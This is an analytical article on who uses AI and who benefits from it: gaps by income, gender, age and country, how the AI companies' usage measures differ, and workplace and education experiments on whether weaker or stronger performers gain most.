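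Doubling a worker's income is associated with an increase in AI use of at most about one percentage point, even allowing for sampling error. Well-paid Koreans use AI more because they tend to have degrees and office jobs. Lower-paid workers still use it less, but this suggests that cheaper subscriptions alone would do little for someone whose job offers few uses for a chatbot.

American data also link AI use to the type of job and to seniority. *AI at Work* (2026), a report by the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative on a survey by the polling company Ipsos, found that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. In Makridis's data, the share of senior leaders who used AI frequently at the end of 2025 was in the low 40s, about twice the share among staff who managed nobody. But the type of work can't be the whole explanation, since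 Bick and colleagues found that workers doing very similar work differ substantially in whether they use AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study has the most reliable income data because it uses official pay records. According to Blank and colleagues' summary, lower-earning workers were less likely to adopt ChatGPT, as were women, while younger and less experienced workers were more likely to. AI users overstating their pay can't explain the difference in adoption by pay.

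Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) classifies jobs as "quality jobs" based on pay and benefits, safety and respect, opportunities to grow, influence over decisions, and control over working hours. Peck (2026), in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs*, reports that Gallup surveyed 17,874 employed adults aged 18 to 75 between January and March, and that 41% had quality jobs. The share was 52% among those who used AI at least weekly and 32% among those who never used it.

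We can also use these figures to compare weekly AI use in quality jobs and other jobs. Chalfant reports that 28% of employees use AI weekly. If 52% of those users have quality jobs, about 36% of employees in quality jobs use AI weekly, compared with about 23% of other employees.

Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, adds that AI users report gains in speed and creativity. One year's answers can't show whether good jobs lead people to use AI or AI makes jobs better. Part of the link between AI use and job quality also comes from the definition of job quality, which includes a worker's influence over how an employer introduces technology. More than 11,000 people answered in both 2025 and 2026, so Gallup could check whether people who started using AI then moved into better jobs or already had them.

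### Gender and age

Gender gaps are now clearer in how often people use AI at work than in whether they use it at all. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a household survey from March. Among people who had used AI for work, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the previous week. Similar shares, 29% of men and 32% of women, had not used it that week.

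The gender gap in overall use of ChatGPT's individual plans has closed. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people with typically feminine names now account for most use worldwide, though men's names are still far more common among users in some countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. The analysis leaves out countries where OpenAI can't classify half or more of users' names. The closed gap is compatible with the survey results because most messages on these plans are personal.

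Age gaps depend on whether researchers measure use or time saved. In Korea, young people are the most likely to use AI, but in the United States, workers aged 25 to 44 are the most likely to say it saves them time. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of this group reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 28% of those aged 45 to 64 and 25% of those aged 18 to 24. The youngest workers may have less control over how they work, or fewer tasks that AI can speed up.

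### Do better-off users gain more from AI?

Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University surveyed 20,275 American workers between June and August 2026. In households with incomes of at least $100,000, 54% of workers said AI saved them an hour or more a week, compared with 19% in households with incomes below $50,000. Their education figures let us distinguish how many people use AI from how many users benefit.

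| | Use AI for work at least monthly | Save an hour or more a week | Savers as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 74% | 59% | 80% |
| High school | 30% | 20% | 67% |

If high school graduates used AI as widely as people with graduate degrees, and two thirds of users still saved at least an hour, 49% of high school graduates would save that much time. That would close about three quarters of the gap, so most of the gap comes from using AI more. This calculation overstates the effect if the people with the most to gain have already started using AI. The survey also recruited people online instead of drawing a random sample, and its one-hour threshold hides large differences in how much time people save. About 8% of workers account for half of the hours saved.

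Among people in the Korean survey who already used AI, time savings showed no statistically significant difference by income or gender. Users saved 3.8% of their working time on average, and the saving was significantly smaller for more experienced workers, by about 1.9 percentage points for every 20 additional years of work experience. If less experienced workers also tend to earn less, this would favour lower earners once they start using AI.

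Blank and colleagues used browsing data, rather than people's own reports, to estimate the gains from ChatGPT outside work. They scored each household by how much of its 2021 browsing was on sites whose functions ChatGPT can largely perform, such as reference and study sites, and used the score to predict who would adopt ChatGPT. They estimate that adoption led households to spend much more time on leisure sites and about the same time on productive ones. Using a model of how people divide their time, they infer that adopters became 76% to 176% more efficient at productive tasks online.

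This assumes that the 2021 score affects later browsing only through ChatGPT. A household with a student in 2021 would score highly, and might have more free time by 2024 because the student had graduated. The researchers adjust for the kinds of website each household visited, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. The scores also explain little of the income gap in adoption. High-income households spent 11.2% of their browsing time on the relevant sites, and low-income households spent 10.0%. By the paper's estimates, this difference would account for only about 0.2 points of the seven-point gap.

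### Do people get better at using AI?

If people learn to use AI by using it, those who started early could keep an advantage even after others catch up in use. Anthropic looked for this in its February 2026 sample by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

| What Anthropic held constant | Extra success of longer-term users |
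|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 points |
| The task | About 3 points |
| The task, model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

The 5-point gap could arise because experienced users use Claude for different tasks. They use it more for work and less for fun. The tasks with the most experienced users include AI research and raising money for start-ups, while newcomers are more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores. When Anthropic compared people within the same O*NET task and the same narrow group of similar requests, such as corporate financial analysis, the gap fell to 3 points.

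The remaining controls adjust for the possibility that experienced users choose a stronger model, use Claude for work where newcomers use it for coursework, or live in countries where Claude works better in the local language. Adding these controls raised the gap to 4 points. This can happen if experienced users do more of the tasks Claude is more likely to fail at. For example, if work conversations fail more often than personal ones and experienced users have more of them, the unadjusted gap would understate their advantage.

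Anthropic's summary describes the result as a 10% higher success rate. That is a relative figure, easy to misread as ten percentage points, and the gap is four more successes in every 100 conversations. This matters much less than the difference in use, where one income group is more than twice as likely as another to use AI several times a week.

Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with practice, for instance by learning how to phrase requests and when to ask for changes. But it acknowledges that skilled people may have joined first. Programmers, for example, were more likely to be early adopters and may have been good at using Claude from the start.

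Dissatisfied people may also have left. Suppose 100 people join, half of whom succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 30 of the less successful people give up within six months, the average among those who remain is 74%. The gap would be about 4 points, as in Anthropic's data, even if nobody improved. Leaving is common enough for this to matter. In Makridis's panel, 17.5% of occasional users at work said in their next survey that they had stopped or almost stopped, compared with 7.1% of frequent users.

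To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to follow accounts from the day they opened, including those that later stopped being used. If people learn, their success rates should rise from where they started. If more able people joined first, early joiners should have done better in their first month than later joiners did in theirs. If dissatisfied people left, those who quit should have had lower success rates before leaving than those who stayed.

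Improvements in Claude complicate all these comparisons, because a person's success rate could rise when a better model comes out. Comparing new and old users of the same model in the same month removes that problem, but then differences between early and late joiners can affect the result. A randomised trial could avoid both problems by giving some people access six months before others and then testing everyone on the same tasks with the same model.

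OpenAI followed accounts over time and found that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than in their first 28 days and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Because this compares people with themselves, able people joining early can't alone explain the rise. New features or changes in people's needs still could.

The sample is 0.1% of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity recorded until the end of May. Only people who joined before about the start of December could have reached six months, so the six-month result comes from roughly the first seven weeks of sign-ups. OpenAI excluded banned users, under-18s and people who sent no messages in the 28 days after opening an account. The data cover only individual plans, so they exclude people who use ChatGPT through an employer's or university's account.

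Neither result shows that people use ChatGPT better. The number of task types is a running total, so it can only rise. Someone might send more messages because ChatGPT is useful, or because its answers need more correction. OpenAI's figures also aren't broken down by income, so they can't show whether richer users deepen their use faster.

### Who gets the strongest models?

Paid plans could give richer people better AI as well as more of it. Anthropic notes that paying Claude.ai users can choose any class of model. In February, they used Opus, then the strongest, for 51% of their conversations. The share was 55% for computing tasks and 45% for educational ones.

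These figures show what work paying users give to the strongest model, but not what those users earn. OpenAI's figures also combine the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. A link between income and access to the best models is therefore plausible, but it has not been measured.

A subscription of $20 a month would take 0.8% of a $30,000 annual income and about 0.13% of a $180,000 one. But many well-paid people don't pay because their employer does, and free plans may be good enough for simple requests. To find out how much the cost matters, researchers could link subscription records to official income data, as Humlum and Vestergaard linked survey answers, and then test whether people on free plans do better work when given a paid one.

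## Is the gap in AI use between countries closing?

AI companies disagree about whether the gap is closing. Microsoft estimates that the gap between rich and poor countries has widened since early 2025. Anthropic finds that Claude use has become slightly more concentrated in the countries that already used it most, while OpenAI says that the gap in ChatGPT use is narrowing. Some of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured, because the same growth can narrow it as a ratio and widen it in percentage points. But that doesn't explain all of it, because poorer countries are not catching up by either measure in Microsoft's figures.

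### Three ways to compare countries

Anthropic compares countries with its AI Usage Index (AUI):

**AUI = share of the world's Claude use ÷ share of the world's working-age population**

The Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country with 2% of the use and 1% of the people scores 2. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. India is still one of the largest users of Claude in total because it has so many people.

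The AUI is a relative measure, so it can't show whether a country's use is growing. If Nigeria's use of Claude doubled while the world's tripled, Nigeria's AUI would fall by a third. Like other figures from one company's logs, the AUI also combines how many people use the product with how much each person uses it, and it leaves out people who use a rival product instead.

OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per head. That figure can rise in every country at once, but it also mixes the use rate with the number of messages each user sends. Ranking countries discards more information. In Microsoft's country ranking, for example, Denmark fell from 20th to 22nd between late 2025 and early 2026, although its use rate rose from 28.7% to 31.2%.

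Microsoft's measure, AI User Share, is the only one of the three that estimates how many people use AI from any of several companies. *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues, explains the calculation. Microsoft starts with Windows users who share diagnostic data and use their device for at least 90 minutes a month, and finds the percentage who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It multiplies this by a factor for how common computers are in the country, then uses the ratio of phone to computer web traffic to estimate how many people use AI on phones. It then subtracts people who probably use AI on both.

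Two invented countries show how much depends on the later steps.

| Step | Richer country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Windows users who use AI | 40% | 40% |
| Factor for access to computers | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who use AI on a computer | 20% | 8% |
| Phone traffic relative to computer traffic | 1 | 2 |
| People who use AI on a phone | 20% | 16% |
| Estimated overlap | 4% | 1.3% |
| AI User Share | 36% | 22.7% |

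Windows users in the two countries are equally likely to use AI, so the whole gap comes from access to devices. Counting device access is reasonable, since people without a device can't use a chatbot. But it means some of the strong correlation between AI User Share and national income (0.83) is built into the formula.

About two thirds of the poorer country's figure comes from assuming that phone users behave like computer users. If people were half as likely to use AI on phones as Misra and colleagues assume, the richer country's share would fall to 28% and the poorer one's to about 15%, a much larger proportional drop. They acknowledge that their assumptions about phones are hard to validate.

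Two other adjustments tend to make countries look more alike. Where few Windows users share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the local figure with the world average. If 50% of a country's Windows users appeared to use AI, the world average were 30%, and the country's sharing rate were half the average, Microsoft would record 40%. Microsoft also sets the computer-access factor at no less than 0.1 to avoid unrealistically low estimates, so it would treat a country with two computers for every 100 people as though it had ten.

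### Percentage points or ratios?

The gap in AI use between two countries can widen in percentage points while the ratio between their usage rates shrinks, as with ChatGPT use in richer and poorer American households. If the share of people using AI rises from 2% to 4% in one country and from 30% to 34% in another, the ratio falls from 15 to 8.5, but the gap grows from 28 points to 30.

Microsoft's published figures allow both comparisons for the Global North (wealthy industrialised countries) and the Global South (most other countries). The first three rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last comes from Microsoft's September edition, as reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

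| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the Global North and South has widened in percentage points each time it was measured, while the ratio has hardly changed. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) says that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North. This is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but relative to where each started, adoption grew by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South. In the first quarter of 2026, it grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the second quarter it grew slightly faster in the South, but the difference is small enough to be due to rounding in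 the published figures.

AI use in the South has been growing at about the same percentage rate as in the North, which is too slow to catch up. At the second quarter's pace of 0.8 points, the South would need just over two years to reach 22.9%, the North's level in the first half of 2025. It would get there roughly three years after the North did. Growth in the North will eventually slow as fewer people are left to adopt AI, and the gap in points could then shrink without any change of policy.

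Averages for such large groups also hide differences between countries. Thailand's use rate grew by 36% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, to 12.4%, which implies a starting rate of about 9.1%. The North's rate fell from 2.5 to 2.2 times Thailand's, but the gap grew from 13.8 to 15.1 percentage points, as in the invented example. In the first half of 2025, Jordan (25.4%) and Costa Rica (25.1%) were almost level with Italy (25.8%).

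Most AI users live in the South. The second-quarter figures, including a world average of 18.8%, imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age population and a little under a third of its AI users. Comparing the number of users would therefore not show that people in the South are much less likely to use AI.

### Why the companies' results differ

Anthropic's March report found that the 20 countries with the highest use of Claude per head accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. This figure gives every country equal weight, so rapid growth in Singapore could raise it as much as rapid growth in a country fifty times its size. It also covers only one product. When someone in Indonesia switches from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, Anthropic's measure of use in Indonesia falls even though the person still uses AI, whereas Microsoft's measure would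 not change.

A gap can also appear to close in one company's data when it isn't closing overall. Suppose the number of AI users rises from 30 to 36 per 100 people in a rich country and from 10 to 12 in a poor one, so the ratio stays at 3. If all the original users use ChatGPT, but the new users choose Gemini in the rich country and ChatGPT in the poor one, the ratio for ChatGPT alone falls from 3 to 2.5.

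The studies also cover different dates and populations. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT use grew faster in lower-income countries between May 2024 and May 2025, measured among people with internet access. Microsoft's series begins in 2025 and covers everyone of working age, including people who are offline. Both results could be right if poorer countries were catching up during 2024 and then stopped, or if they are catching up only among people who are already online.

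Some countries are missing or poorly measured. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in China. Microsoft includes it, but Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited for Russia and Iran and partly for China. China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so Microsoft must count it in the South, where errors in its figure would have a large effect on the average. Microsoft also lists Iran (up 31%) and Russia (up 25%) among the 15 economies where use has grown fastest since June 2025, but the warning makes those figures hard to rely on.

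Price probably affects some measures more than others. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is almost 10% of a $2,500 annual income and 0.3% of an $80,000 one. People on free plans count fully in AI User Share, but the usage limits on those plans would hold down messages per head and the AUI in countries where few people can pay.

Microsoft's figures are the best estimates of the use rate because they cover several products and include people who are offline. They are least reliable for the poorest countries, where computers are scarce and the estimates rely most on assumptions about phones.

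### The forecast for American states

Anthropic has forecast when use of Claude will even out, but only across American states. The forecast in Anthropic's January report came from a simple model in which every state moves towards an AUI of 1:

**AUI now = (AUI three months ago)^β**

If β is between 0 and 1, states with an AUI above 1 fall toward 1 and states below 1 rise toward it. The distance from 1, measured in logarithms, is multiplied by β each quarter, so it halves every ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β) quarters. Anthropic estimated β at about 0.77 by comparing August with November 2025. The table shows the path of a state that starts with an AUI of 2.

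| | β = 0.77 | β = 0.90 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 1.28 | 1.58 | 1.95 |
| After two years | 1.09 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| After five years | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.76 |
| Time for the gap to halve | 8 months | 20 months | 17 years |

A β of 0.99 matches the slow spread of important technologies across the United States in the twentieth century. With a β of 0.77, the gap halves in under nine months and has mostly closed after two years. Allowing for some uncertainty, Anthropic forecast equal use in two to five years.

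The next report, with data from February 2026, changed the forecast to five to nine years. Convergence had continued but slowed. The ten states with the highest use per head had 38% of population-adjusted use in February, down from 40% in November. If "equal" means as close to 1 as the original model got after two years, the new forecast implies a β of about 0.90 to 0.94.

The first forecast was unreliable because it extended a single three-month change over several years. Comparing two snapshots also tends to exaggerate convergence, because some states will have had unusually high use in the August sample by chance, perhaps from one large local project, and will have fallen back by November. If such temporary variation made up 23% of the differences between states in August, the estimate of β would be 0.77 even if no state's underlying use had changed.

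Chance can't easily explain the whole result, though. Chance would reshuffle the states without making them more alike overall, but the Gini coefficient for use per person fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November and was still below its August level in February.

The model also assumes that all states will end up with equal use, which Anthropic's own findings give reason to doubt. The share of a state's workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two thirds of the differences in AUI. A 1% higher share is associated with 0.36% higher use per head, so a state with twice the share would have about 28% more use. Washington, D.C. and Virginia are unlikely to lose their software industries in five years. Use may therefore settle at different levels in different states, and any predicted date for equal use would then be wrong.

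Anthropic has not made the same forecast for countries. It found no evidence that low-use countries were catching up between August and November 2025, and by February 2026 they had fallen slightly further behind. The model cannot produce a catch-up date while countries are moving apart. American states share a language, a currency and nearly universal internet access, so their convergence is weak evidence about whether Nigeria will catch up with Singapore.

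### How much do internet access and language explain?

Microsoft attributes the gap mainly to electricity, internet access and digital skills. According to its figures, 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South use the internet. Dividing AI use by internet use puts AI use among internet users at about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access and 23% of its internet users still used AI, its AI use rate would be 21% instead of 15.4%. That would close nearly half of the gap recorded in the first quarter of 2026.

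This estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those online and might be slower to take up AI. The other half of the gap would remain even with equal access. Part of that half may be explained by basic digital skills, which 70.1% of people in the North have, compared with 48.2% in the South.

Misra and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. In the 15 economies with the least internet access among those they could measure individually, they found that an average of 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% in the other economies. In Zambia, 12% of the working-age population used AI, but 34% of people online did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10% and 33%.

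These figures suggest that many people would use AI if they could get online, but the comparison favors the 15 economies, partly because many of the others are also poor. Where only a third of people are online, those who are online are likely to be students, professionals and city-dwellers, who use AI more in every country. The minimum computer-access factor may also inflate the estimates for these countries.

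Language could be another barrier. In South Korea, use rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, the fastest growth of any economy. Microsoft links this to the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. In Japan, use rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a world average of 1.5. On a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored nine points lower.

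The timing is consistent with better language support increasing AI use, but other things changed too. Microsoft also mentions new national policies in Japan and a wider choice of AI products there. Improvements in Korean and Japanese also reached people who already had computers, fast connections and office jobs. Models have improved in Swahili and Yoruba as well, but no African country is among the 15 economies where use grew fastest. Language support may help most where people already have the other things they need to use AI.

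The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds poor data, weak management and weak institutions to the list of barriers. It recommends "small AI", affordable tools that do a specific task and work in local languages, over trying to build the most advanced models. A tool that lets a farmer identify a crop disease by phone, for example, could be useful without a subscription or much digital skill. Even with many AI users, a country can lack the firms and public services needed to turn their use into higher output.

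### What people in poorer countries use AI for

Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but coursework's share of use is highest in the countries with the lowest income per person, and the share for personal matters is highest in rich countries. Anthropic explains this as a normal pattern of adoption, in which a country's first users tend to be students and technical workers with a specific need, and people who ask about recipes or football come later. This pattern also explains why Anthropic found more complex use in some poorer countries.

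Differences between countries are easy to over-interpret. Anthropic reports that people in Brazil use Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. That makes these uses distinctive rather than common, since software engineering is still the most common use in almost every country.

If early users are the people with the most to gain, the average gain per user in a poor country may be high now and fall as use spreads. Doubling the use rate would then less than double the total benefit. The average gain could also rise, because a chatbot may be worth more to people who have no doctor or teacher nearby. Usage data can't show which will happen, but trials in countries such as Kenya and Sierra Leone can compare people who were given AI with people who weren't.

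Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's replies tends to match that of the user's request, and suggests that countries with more educated populations may benefit more even if they use Claude at the same rate as others. This is plausible for complex professional work. But the match could just mean that Claude gives plain answers to plain questions, and those may be the most useful answers.

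The size of the gap in benefit also depends on how researchers value time. Suppose AI saves two workers two hours a week each, and one earns $50 an hour while the other earns $3. Fan and Nguyen value time saved at the hourly wage, so they would put the first worker's gain at $100 a week and the second's at $6. The first gain is almost 17 times larger in dollars, but if both work 40 hours a week, each gain equals 5% of the worker's pay.

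## Who gains most when AI use is tested in experiments?

In most workplace experiments, AI has helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. Researchers have found this among customer support agents, writers, consultants and programmers, and among Argentine adults with different levels of education. The best-known exception is a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, where the more successful gained and the less successful lost. These results describe people who were given an AI tool, and many of the tools are now several generations old.

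### How a trial shows who gains

Researchers first measure how well each participant works without AI, then randomly choose who gets it. They compare the two groups to find the average effect. To see who gained more, they repeat the comparison separately for people who started out weak and people who started out strong.

Suppose novices write 10 reports a week without AI and 13 with it, while experts go from 20 to 24.

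| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 13 | +30% |
| Experts | 20 | 24 | +20% |
| Experts' output relative to novices' | 2 | 1.85 | Narrower |
| Gap in reports | 10 | 11 | Wider |

As with AI use in different countries, the gap can narrow as a ratio but widen in absolute terms. If clients pay a fixed price per report, the experts' lead in earnings grows.

The grading scale can also affect who appears to gain most. If graders mark work from 1 to 7, a writer who already scores 6 has little room to improve, so marks may converge even if AI helps everyone. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

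Chance can also make groups converge, as it may have done among American states. People who do badly one month tend to do better the next, even without help. To avoid mistaking this recovery for a benefit of AI, a fair test compares weak performers who got AI with equally weak performers who didn't.

### Where weaker performers gained more

The most influential evidence comes from a gradual rollout rather than a randomised trial. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. Their employer introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested replies, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, a gain of about half an issue an hour,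 while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed both as a ratio and in issues per hour. The quality of the best agents' conversations fell slightly.

The assistant's supplier trained it on recorded support chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. This probably explains why novices gained more than top performers, who had little to learn from suggestions based on their own habits. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Agents who had used it for a few months also remained faster when software outages made it unavailable, which suggests that they had learned something, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

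Managers decided who got the assistant and when. Agents who received it were resolving 2.0 issues an hour before they got it, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. To account for this, the researchers compared each agent's results before and after getting the assistant, alongside those of colleagues who did not yet have it. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar average results, but the researchers had no data on its control group.

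*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports an early 2023 experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals did two writing tasks, such as a press release or a short report. A random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised graders' marks by 18%.

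People who did well on the first writing task tended to do well on the second, but the correlation was much weaker with ChatGPT (0.14) than without it (0.41). With ChatGPT, people with low marks on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people with high marks scored the same as before. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

The marks converged largely because people handed in ChatGPT's work. A third of the group submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited, and most of the others changed very little. Their marks were no higher than those graders gave to raw ChatGPT output. So although weaker writers produced better documents, the experiment doesn't show that their own writing improved.

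Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as developing and marketing a new product, consultants in the bottom half on an earlier assessment improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The gap between the two groups also narrowed in points, unless the top half's starting scores were nearly three times as high.

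The researchers also gave consultants a brand strategy case in which the right answer depended on clues in interview notes that GPT-4 missed. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short lesson in writing prompts. Harvard Business School's summary doesn't split these results by skill, so it is unclear whether using GPT-4 lowered accuracy most among the weaker consultants.

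*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. The version tested, from 2022–23, completed code as people typed. Developers who used it finished 26% more "pull requests" (pieces of work submitted for colleagues to review), though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

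Only the Microsoft data allowed a comparison by experience. Recent hires and junior staff seemed to gain more, though Cui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Recent hires were also more likely to try Copilot (82% against 72%). MIT Sloan notes that the companies designed and ran the trials, and the researchers analysed the results. Accenture had abandoned another trial after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. Adding that trial's incomplete data lowers the overall estimate from 26% to 21%.

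These experiments compare people in similar jobs, often at the same firm, where hiring has removed many of the differences between them. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, instead recruited 1,174 Argentine adults with different levels of education. In late 2025, the participants used several documents to work out what was going wrong in a business and replied to an email from an imaginary boss. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

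| Score, in standard deviations | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Gain from AI | 1.24 | 0.83 | |
| With AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. Everyone then answered further questions about the task without AI. Among people who had used the assistant, the more educated scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on these questions. Less educated people who had used it still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so part of their gain lasted at least a few minutes. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard. Participants chose their own level of effort, so this comparison doesn't prove that effort caused the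 difference.

A gap can also narrow because the best people get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomised trial with 5,940 new support agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, in early 2024. The assistant, which used Alibaba's Qwen models, suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. On average, customers gave slightly better ratings, but they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

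Ratings rose by 0.81 points out of five for the lowest-rated fifth of agents and fell by 0.28 for the highest-rated fifth. Agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer. More of their customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these agents worked. They found little sign that top agents had harder cases or relied too much on the AI, whose suggestions these agents used in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated fifth.

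Ordinary recovery may account for part of these effects, so their size is doubtful. The researchers ranked agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial, and customers rate only about 15% of chats, so some agents were in the bottom fifth through bad luck. The paper's basic equation adjusts for the agent, the day and conditions on the previous day, such as how many chats the agent was handling at once. If the estimates for each fifth adjust for nothing more, they would include these agents' recovery in the effect of AI. Among bottom-fifth agents with the assistant, the average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, an increase almost equal to the estimated effect. AI could have caused all of that rise only if similar agents without it did not recover at all.

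### Where stronger performers gained more, or some people lost

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave business advice from GPT-4 to a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, who ran farms, restaurants, clothes shops and internet cafés. The advice had no clear average effect on revenue and profit over five months. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the AI, while those who had been doing badly did 8% to 10% worse, depending on the version of the paper.

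If two shops made $100 and $200 a week, these effects would change their revenue to about $92 and $230, widening the gap both in dollars and as a ratio. According to Otis and colleagues, both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. This trial also came closer to measuring benefit than most of the others, because revenue depends on whether customers come, while a grader can reward a marketing plan for being convincing.

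METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that AI could slow down even very skilled people. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in familiar open-source projects, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used a coding tool with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected to save 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that they had saved 20%. People can therefore badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. The trial included no novices, so it can't show whether less experienced people would have done better.

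METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools, reported in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these results unreliable and thought the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

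Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 also gave mixed results. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there usually gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most, which widened the gap between them and weaker pupils. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, studied the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils rarely opened the tutor, and their gains were small and much like those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, by Liu and colleagues, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations.

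The Tennessee result illustrates that pupils who are offered a tool may not use it. If one pupil in ten uses a tutor and each user gains 0.3 standard deviations, the average gain for everyone offered it is only 0.03. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, so most pupils probably used the tutor.

A widely cited finding that the strongest performers gain most from AI should no longer count as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of top materials scientists but done little for the bottom third. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

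### Does the need for judgement explain the difference?

Reviews of the research support the general pattern, but results vary widely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that larger gains for less skilled people are a consistent theme of controlled experiments. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools 16 estimates for programming and finds an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The estimates differ far more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, their spread implies that AI would reduce productivity in about a quarter of settings.

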